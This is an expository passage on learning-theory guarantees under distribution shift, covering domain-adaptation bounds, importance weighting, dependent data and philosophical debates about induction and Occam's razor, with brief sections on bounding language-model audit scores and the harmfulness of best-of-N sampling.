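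For learning, the distance d_H(P, Q), which compares only the error events of hypotheses in H, can replace τ in the extended guarantee. But finding the mistakes under Q takes labelled data from Q, which the learner may not have. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use the inputs on which two hypotheses disagree:

D(P, Q) = sup |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, taken over all pairs h, h′ in H.

They define their distance as twice this and then halve it in the bound. Two thresholds disagree on an interval of weights. The numbers of even and odd readings in an interval differ by at most one, so D is 1/400 for the two scales.

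Unlabelled inputs say nothing about whether the labels agree, so the bound has an extra term. Let h° be the hypothesis with the smallest sum of risks under P and Q, and let λ be that sum. Then

R_Q(h) ≤ R(h) + D(P, Q) + λ for every h in H.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong under Q only where h° is wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h°) + Q(h ≠ h°). Q(h ≠ h°) exceeds P(h ≠ h°) by at most D. Under P, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so P(h ≠ h°) is at most R(h) + R(h°). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

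For the two scales, λ is 0 because one threshold is perfect in both markets. A hypothesis with zero risk in the first market then has a risk of at most 0.0025 in the second. A threshold of 999 g reaches this limit, since it misclassifies only papayas that weigh exactly 999 g.

The λ term is necessary. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, place training and target inputs on alternating points of a line, as with the two scales, but make every training label negative and every target label positive. D is tiny, and each distribution has a perfect threshold, but no threshold is good for both, so λ is close to 1. ERM learns to label inputs negative and is wrong on nearly every target input. A cleverer algorithm could not avoid the problem, because the labelled training data and the unlabelled target inputs would look the same if every target label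 were negative.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a problem with methods that transform the inputs until a classifier can no longer tell the two distributions apart. The transformation reduces the distance D but may increase λ. If it makes tasty papayas from one market look like tasteless ones from the other, D can be near 0 while every rule does badly in at least one market.

The class-restricted bound can also be worse than the TV bound. Feng and Tian consider the case in which P and Q are identical. If the best rule has a risk of 0.20, λ is 0.40, so the class-restricted bound on ERM's risk is 0.60 + 2ε, while the TV bound is 0.20 + 2ε. Feng and Tian also describe an extension from *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009), which replaces the probability that two hypotheses disagree with the expected loss between them, so that the distance applies to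 numerical predictions too.

To test the theory, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish favourable from unfavourable product reviews. They approximated the distance between two kinds of product by how well a linear classifier could tell their reviews apart. Classifiers made more mistakes on clothing reviews when their training data came from more distant products. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing, but its curve had roughly the same shape as the actual error curve.

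The same theory can be used to decide when to stop using data from P. Suppose the values in the bound are chosen to resemble the review data. Once the learner has about 3,130 labelled examples from Q, the bound is smallest when the learner ignores P altogether, however many examples from P are available.

### Reweighting the sample

If the distribution of inputs changes but the label probabilities for each input do not, the learner can correct for the shift by multiplying each loss by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The expected weighted loss under P then equals the risk under Q. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) estimates the weights by training a classifier on equal numbers of training and target inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability r of coming from the training data, the input's weight is 1/r − 1.

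In the earlier example of two markets with different shares of unripe, ripe and overripe papayas, the weights are 1.5, 0.6 and 1.33. The total variation distance is 0.2, so with ε = 0.03 and no weights, the excess risk is at most 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. The correct weights remove the 0.40 term, but the weighted losses can be as large as 1.5. This raises ε from 0.03 to 0.045, so the excess risk is at most 0.09.

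Weighting cannot help with the two scales, because P gives odd readings probability zero. Where P gives a target input a very small probability, the weight is very large and a few observations dominate the average. Weighting also depends on inputs being labelled the same way under both distributions. When Enabe and Provasi tested a guarantee for weighted losses on real data, it fell short of its stated coverage once, and its coverage varied with how much the labels had shifted.

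### Auditing a language model on fixed responses

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) applies total variation to tests of whether a language model follows principles such as being helpful and harmless. Many such tests score responses from a fixed dataset, whereas users see responses the model writes itself. Given an unclear request, a model may ask a question, answer, refuse or offer a limited alternative, and a fixed set of responses does not show how often it does each.

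Let P be the distribution of prompts with the dataset's responses, and Q the distribution of the same prompts with the model's own responses. Razeghi shows that if a misconduct score lies between 0 and L, its averages under P and Q differ by at most 2L · TV(P, Q). The lemma on bounded functions gives a bound half as large, L · TV(P, Q). Since the prompts are the same, TV(P, Q) is the average over prompts of the TV distance between the two distributions of responses to each prompt.

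For whole responses, this distance is usually close to 1. If the dataset contains two responses to a prompt and the model has a combined probability of one in a million of writing either of them word for word, TV for that prompt is at least 0.999999. The bound then allows almost any difference in average score, though the actual difference may be small if the model gives similar answers in different words. If the score depends only on the type of response, we need only compare how often each type occurs. When those frequencies differ by 0.2 in TV, the average scores differ by at most 0.2 · L.

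### Integral probability boundaries

A single distance allows the same error whatever risk the learner measured. With a TV distance of 0.3, a rule with a risk of 0.01 under P could have a risk of 0.31 under Q. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, replace the distance with a function g for which

R_Q(h) ≤ g(R(h)) for every hypothesis h.

In one example, a classifier's users belong to three groups, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the cases in testing but 40%, 20% and 40% in use. The classifier's error rate within each group stays the same. The risk in use is highest when as many of the errors as possible come from the group whose share grew most. A risk of 0.01 in testing could come entirely from the third group, whose share grows fourfold, so the risk in use is at most 0.04.

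| Risk in testing | Limit from TV | Limit from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The two limits agree only for testing risks from 0.10 to 0.30. In that range, the worst-case hypothesis is wrong on all of the third group and on none of the first, whose share shrinks. The improvement is greatest for hypotheses with low risk, which ERM tends to select.

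The same reasoning applies to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a scoring rule picks one. The selected response can be harmful only if at least one of the N is harmful, so if a fraction α of single responses is harmful, the selected response is harmful with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. For α = 0.001 and N = 10, this bound is about 0.01. The TV distance between single and selected responses can be about 0.70, in which case the bound from TV distance is also about 0.70.

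Kulynych and Asoodeh also estimated how often a Llama model would comply with harmful requests after a change in the software that runs it. On one benchmark, the limits on this rate stayed within five percentage points of the original. When they also compressed the model's weights, the limits became loose, which they take as a sign that the model may need a new audit. They recommend a single distance for making two distributions as similar as possible, because one number is easier to minimise than a curve. Boundaries also bring no improvement for the functions that define the Wasserstein distance.

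### Dependent observations

TV can also measure the effect of dependence within the sample. Papayas tasted on successive days may come from the same shipment, so n tastings are not n independent draws. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) defines the mixing coefficient β(k) as the TV distance between the joint distribution of past and future observations k steps apart and the distribution they would have if past and future were independent. If β(k) falls quickly, we can cut the series into blocks and use every other block, because the gaps make the blocks we use nearly independent. *Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* (2026) states that treating m such blocks as exactly independent adds at most 2(m − 1)β(k) to the probability of failure. If β(k) is ½ᵏ and we divide 10,000 observations into blocks of 20, every other block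 gives m = 250, and the added probability is less than 0.0005. The same argument applies to the 250 skipped blocks, but the guarantee is still roughly that of 250 independent observations, so the margin for one fixed hypothesis rises from 0.014 to about 0.09. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) credits Bin Yu with using blocks to extend uniform convergence to dependent data in 1994.

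## What the guarantee justifies about learning from experience

In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he considered two kinds of argument for such conclusions and rejected both. A demonstrative argument, such as a mathematical proof, cannot work because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. A probable argument, which relies on experience, already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

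The 2ε guarantee is a mathematical theorem with a conclusion about unobserved cases. It does not refute Hume, because it has premises about the world and the learner:

- The observations and the future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution P.
- The learner chose the class H before seeing the sample.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the uniform deviation is at most ε.

It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM's choice has a risk within 2ε of the smallest in H.

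The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argued in their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that theorems of this kind bear on Hume's problem. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), they reject the view that people can justify their methods of inference only by adjusting methods and beliefs until they fit together. They cite evidence that the results of this adjustment are fragile and unreliable. In their view, justifying a method means showing that it is likely to lead to correct conclusions. They call ERM "enumerative induction" and stress that it makes sense only with significant limits on H, because an unlimited class allows every possible inference about new cases.

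If H has a finite VC dimension and the sample is large enough, the premise about the uniform deviation follows from the other two and needs no separate evidence. A learner who relies on total variation can let H contain every rule, but has to know that P has few possible outcomes. That version of the argument also involves less inference about unseen cases. Outcomes missing from the sample have probability 0 under P̂, so their true probability is at most TV(P̂, P). If TV(P̂, P) is at most 0.05, each future observation has at least a 95% chance of exactly repeating something in the sample. A learner who predicts a papaya's taste from its precise weight meets a new weight every time, but can still have a guarantee if H contains only thresholds.

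### One fixed distribution

Sterkenburg notes that the premise of independent draws from one distribution is itself a kind of assumption that nature is uniform, and Strevens (2009) makes a similar point in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*. The theorem therefore cannot persuade someone who doubts that the future will resemble the past. Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that justifying an inductive rule by itself is circular and justifying it by another rule starts a regress. Using probabilities does not help, he argues, because the assumption that evidence supports conclusions through probabilities also needs justification.

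But a fixed P does not determine which predictions to make. Suppose a learner has tasted 1,000 papayas of different weights. Countless rules fit all 1,000 labels but make different predictions for other weights. The assumption gives no reason to prefer any of these rules, so a version of Hume's problem remains even for someone who accepts that P is fixed.

Sometimes the learner can make the premise true. Suppose a historian wants a rule for dating an archive's letters by their handwriting, and picks 10,000 of them with a random number generator. The picks are independent draws from the archive, and the guarantee covers any letter picked later in the same way. The historian still has to trust the generator, but need not assume that the letters resemble each other.

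No such procedure can sample the future. Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, traces this objection to Leibniz. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz that if he compared pairs of one young and one old person, and the young person lived longer in 1,000 pairs and the old person in 500, it was safe to conclude that the young person was twice as likely to live longer. Leibniz replied that new diseases appear, so no number of recorded deaths limits what can happen later.

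Shafer doubts that the premise holds in many applications. Exchangeability, a slightly weaker premise, requires only that the probability of a series of observations does not depend on their order. He reports that the data sets used to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, so researchers routinely shuffle them first. Shuffling makes the training and test observations comparable, but the test error is then measured on a mixture of older and newer cases, which may differ from future cases.

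In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) answer that the premise is reasonable for some real problems, such as reading handwritten postal codes, and that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. The extended guarantee quantifies this, since a shift of at most τ in total variation adds at most 2τ to the limit on excess risk. But inferring a small τ from past stability uses the kind of argument that Hume rejected.

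Shafer also describes defensive forecasting, a method that needs no P. Each day a forecaster states a probability p of rain and then sees whether it rains. We can treat a statistical test of the forecasts as a gambler who bets at the stated odds, and the forecasts fail the test if the gambler grows rich. Suppose the gambler's stake changes continuously with p. If the gambler would bet on rain at low values of p and against it at high ones, the stake is zero at some value in between, and the forecaster states that value. If the gambler would bet on rain at every p, the forecaster states 1, and a bet on rain at those odds cannot make a profit. If the gambler would always bet against rain, the forecaster states 0 for the same reason. The gambler therefore never gains, whether or not it rains.

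This guarantee is weaker than a limit on excess risk. In a town where it rains on half of all days, forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day could pass many such tests without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Reliable prediction and true theories

Other critics object that induction is about more than prediction. Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, agrees that the theory is highly relevant to induction, but holds that induction also aims at understanding. Strevens wonders how the theory could explain the acceptance of Newtonian physics. Harman and Kulkarni reply that they never meant it as a complete theory of inductive reasoning. They concentrated on it because it allows mathematical proofs, and Hume's problem concerns what one can show about induction without relying on experience.

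A rule with low risk also need not be true. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the best rule under the 0–1 loss always predicts heads, even though the coin lands tails 45% of the time. Strevens concludes that we can regard such a rule as useful but not as true.

In *Reliable Reasoning*, a review of the book, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) add that a learner who wants accurate predictions should sometimes choose a hypothesis they know is false. Suppose a learner uses least squares to fit a curve to 20 observations whose noise has a variance of 1. Each additional coefficient they estimate adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the expected average squared error in estimating the curve at the observed inputs. If the true curve has a quadratic term, but omitting it adds only 0.01 to that error, the learner reduces the error by 0.04 by leaving the term out, even though they know it exists.

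Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also reject the book's most ambitious argument, that a method which weighs fit against something like simplicity may give us reason to think we are not brains in vats, fed false experiences. The hypothesis that we are brains in vats can make the same predictions as ordinary science. The two then have the same risk under every P, so no guarantee about risk is a reason to prefer either. Their more practical example is a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may have low risk today, but it would fail if a government laundry programme changed the distribution of stains without changing anyone's health.

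### Justification relative to a class

The guarantee requires the learner to choose H before seeing the sample. This premise is easier to secure than the premise about P, because it depends only on what the learner does. After seeing a sample, anyone can write down a rule that fits it perfectly and declare that H contains only this rule. That class has VC dimension 0, but the guarantee does not apply, because a different sample would have led to a different class.

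The learner cannot use the theory to decide which class to choose. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who objected in 1999 that the theorems help only if, "by good fortune", a small class chosen in advance contains a rule that fits the data closely.

Sterkenburg accepts this and concludes that ERM is justified relative to a model, by which he means the hypothesis class. A learner who has reason to think that H contains a good rule also has reason to trust ERM to find one nearly as good. A sceptic can ask for a justification of H, then for a justification of that, and so on without end. Sterkenburg sides with a philosophical tradition, which he traces to Charles Sanders Peirce among others, that does not try to answer such a sceptic. In this tradition, people always start with some beliefs they do not doubt, and the useful question is how to improve those beliefs with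 new data.

He acknowledges that, in practice, developers of neural networks often try several designs until one works instead of deriving a hypothesis class from stated assumptions. They then justify the result by its performance on separate test data.

The same view explains why general guarantees for ERM are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, by which every learning algorithm fails on some distribution. Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald proposed this explanation in their 2021 paper *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. ERM takes two inputs, a sample and a class, and for every class of finite VC dimension it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in that class. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to an algorithm that takes only a sample, such as ERM with the class already fixed.

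For example, let H contain only thresholds on weight, and suppose tasty and tasteless papayas alternate in hundreds of narrow weight bands. Every threshold then has a risk near ½. ERM fails in the sense of the no-free-lunch theorems, because another algorithm with a more suitable class could do much better. But ERM's excess risk over the best threshold is still small, as the guarantee requires.

### A reason to prefer simpler classes

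Sterkenburg derives a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simplicity, from the link between VC dimension and the guarantee. A learner must use a simple class, meaning one with a low VC dimension, to have the guarantee. Since a learner should aim to have the guarantee, it should also aim to keep the class simple. He calls this a means-ends argument because it recommends simplicity as a means to reliable learning, without assuming that the truth is simple.

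The weak point, as he says, is the claim that a learner should aim for the guarantee. Taken to the extreme, this would mean choosing a class with a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. How small the class should be depends on what the learner knows. In the earlier exercise on heart attacks, the class with two measurements has the better guarantee, but a doctor who knows that age matters has a reason to prefer the class with five.

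The argument also does not favour simple individual hypotheses. A class of three polynomials of degree 1,000 has a very small VC dimension, however complicated the polynomials are. Sterkenburg cites Herrmann's 2020 result that an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from small classes of complicated hypotheses, has a parallel guarantee. Unlike the length of a hypothesis's description, the VC dimension of a class does not depend on the choice of language or code.

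### Two justifications of ERM

In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg separates two benefits that a learner gets when the uniform deviation is at most ε. One is the 2ε guarantee, which he calls a reliability bound. It compares the risk with the smallest risk in H, which is unknown, and is worth little if H contains only bad rules. The other is the "what you see is what you get" bound, R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε, which is the first step in the proof of the guarantee and limits the risk to a known number. Since ε limits the gap between training error and risk in both directions, a high training error also indicates that the chosen rule is poor and that the learner should look for a better class.

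Switching to a new class after seeing the training error violates the assumption that the learner chose the class beforehand. Structural risk minimisation, another of Vapnik's methods, avoids this by planning the switch in advance. The learner lists several classes, gives each a share of the permitted failure probability δ, and calculates a margin of error for each. The learner then picks the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and its class's margin.

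Suppose we predict heart attacks using either the two-measurement class or the five-measurement class that contains it, and we assign half of δ = 0.05 to each. With 10,000 patients, Vapnik's basic bound gives margins of about 0.065 and 0.095. The method therefore uses the three extra measurements only if they reduce the training error by more than about 0.03.

Norton objects that such a preference for simpler classes works only if the facts of the domain happen to match it, so it is really an assumption about the world. In the example, the preference weakens the guarantee very little if that assumption is false. ERM on the five-measurement class alone has a margin of 0.0943. Structural risk minimisation has a margin of 0.0646 if it chooses from the smaller class and 0.0947 otherwise, so the preference can reduce the margin by about 0.03 and increase it by only 0.0004.

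Sterkenburg replies to Norton that the preference is a strategy, and he quotes Grünwald's remark that a strategy is "clever" or "stupid" rather than true or false. He concedes that the theory does not determine how to divide the larger class. A learner who put age and income in the smaller class, instead of blood pressure and body-mass index, would get the same margins. He also has no proof that every method with comparable guarantees must trade fit for simplicity, although he proves that ERM alone cannot have such guarantees when the combined class has an infinite VC dimension.

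### Popper's degrees of falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observations would contradict it. He regarded theories that are easier to falsify as simpler, and he measured falsifiability by the number of observations needed to contradict a theory. Harman and Kulkarni call the corresponding property of a class its "Popper dimension". VC dimension is related to falsifiability because, if a class shatters a set of inputs, no labels for those inputs can contradict the class.

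The two dimensions can differ greatly. The VC dimension is the largest n for which H shatters at least one set of n points, whereas the Popper dimension, applied to classification, requires H to shatter every set of n points. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, but their Popper dimension is 2 because they cannot shatter three points in a row, where no straight line separates the middle point from both of the others. With 100 measurements instead of two, the Popper dimension is still 2, but the VC dimension of the corresponding class is 101, so the sample size that guarantees a given ε rises about 34-fold.

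The rules that predict "positive" when sin(θx) is above zero are a more extreme case. None of them labels the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 as positive, positive, negative and positive, so four observations can falsify the whole class. Yet its VC dimension is infinite, and ERM has no guarantee that holds for every distribution. Popper also linked simplicity to having few adjustable parameters, and these rules have only one, θ.

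Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik argued in 2009 that VC dimension is the better measure of falsifiability. There is less agreement on whether it measures simplicity. Harman and Kulkarni prefer to call it an alternative to simplicity. Vapnik wrote in 1998 that Occam's razor is misleading and that statistical theory should perhaps discard it. Sterkenburg thinks it is reasonable to call a class simple if it can fit few patterns, though other notions of simplicity exist.

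The guarantee also supports the view, which Popper rejected, that surviving tests can count as inductive evidence for a theory. If a papaya rectangle fits 10,000 observations without a mistake, Vapnik's sharper bound puts its risk at 0.016 or less with 95% confidence. The same perfect fit would be no evidence of low risk if the hypothesis came from a class that could have fitted any labels.

### A Bayesian objection

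A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible distribution, called the prior, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. To a Bayesian, ERM can look fundamentally confused, because it starts with a loss and leaves the probabilities implicit. For example, minimising the squared loss is the same as maximum likelihood if each outcome equals the prediction plus bell-curve noise of fixed width. The objection is that users of ERM adopt the squared loss without noticing this assumption. Risk also discards information, since two rules with equal risk can give different predictions in every case.

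Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, replies that it solves a precisely defined problem, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which is to find, with high probability, a rule with small excess risk. He grants that it is debatable whether this problem represents real learning well. He cites Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem as a step towards solving the one at hand. For example, a learner who only has to predict the tosses of a biased coin needs to know which side is more likely, not the exact probability.

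The sample sizes needed for the two versions of the 2ε guarantee support Vapnik's advice. In the earlier example with 20 yes-or-no measurements, learning the whole of P took about 100,000 times as many observations as comparing 1,000 hypotheses. The guarantee also holds for the squared loss under any P, provided the loss has a limited range, so the noise does not have to be bell-shaped.

The objection is stronger when the user needs probabilities. Under the 0–1 loss, the best rule predicts "no heart attack" both for a patient with a 5% chance of one and for a patient with a 45% chance. But a learner can fix this without a prior by choosing a different loss, such as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (recorded as 0 or 1). The expected value of that loss is smallest when the stated probability is correct. Pathak considers the main shortcoming of PAC learning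 to be its requirement that the guarantee hold even for the worst-case distribution.

### What "with 95% probability" refers to

With a prior, one can calculate the probability that a chosen rule is good, given the sample. The 2ε guarantee does not provide that probability. Its 95% is a probability over the samples the learner might draw, assessed before it draws one. Strevens gives the example of a traveller about to board an aircraft who wants to know whether the current theory of aerodynamics is right. On his reading of learning theory, one can tell the traveller only that a good method produced the theory.

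Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 tipsters guess by tossing a coin, and one is always right. Someone picks a tipster at random and checks six predictions. For each tipster, the error rate on the six predictions differs from the true risk by less than 0.5 with probability at least 62/64, or about 96.9%. The difference reaches 0.5 only when a guesser gets all six right or all six wrong, which happens with probability 2/64.

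When the tipster gets all six right, the error rate is 0. If that is less than 0.5 away from the risk, the risk is below 0.5 and the tipster is not a guesser. But if we tested all 1,000 tipsters, about 16 guessers would get a perfect score by luck, along with the one who is always right, so the probability that this tipster is not a guesser is only about 6%. The guarantee is still correct, because the error rate is 0.5 or more away from the risk in only about 3% of all tests. Half of those are perfect scores by guessers, who get about 94% of all perfect scores.

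Sterkenburg describes two ways to draw a conclusion about the sample at hand from the guarantee. The first, which follows the statistician Ronald Fisher, is that either the training error is close to the risk or something exceptional has happened, and we can reasonably dismiss the second possibility. This reasoning fails for the tipsters, because a tipster who is always right is even rarer than a lucky guesser. The second follows Jerzy Neyman, who justified a policy instead of a belief. Someone who always acts as if the training error were accurate to within ε will be wrong in at most 5% of cases in the long run. This is true of the tipsters too, but it helps little if someone bets only on those with perfect scores.

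Testing the chosen rule on fresh data gives a narrower margin, but Sterkenburg notes that it raises the same question of interpretation. Replying to Strevens, Harman and Kulkarni argue that a learning method offers one kind of evidential support. If ERM selects a rule that classifies a new case as positive, the sample and the features of the case together support that classification.

How strong a belief this support justifies depends on what else the learner knows. If half of all tipsters were always right instead of one in 1,000, the probability that a tipster with six correct predictions is not a guesser would be about 98% instead of 6%. The predictions and the 96.9% guarantee are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.
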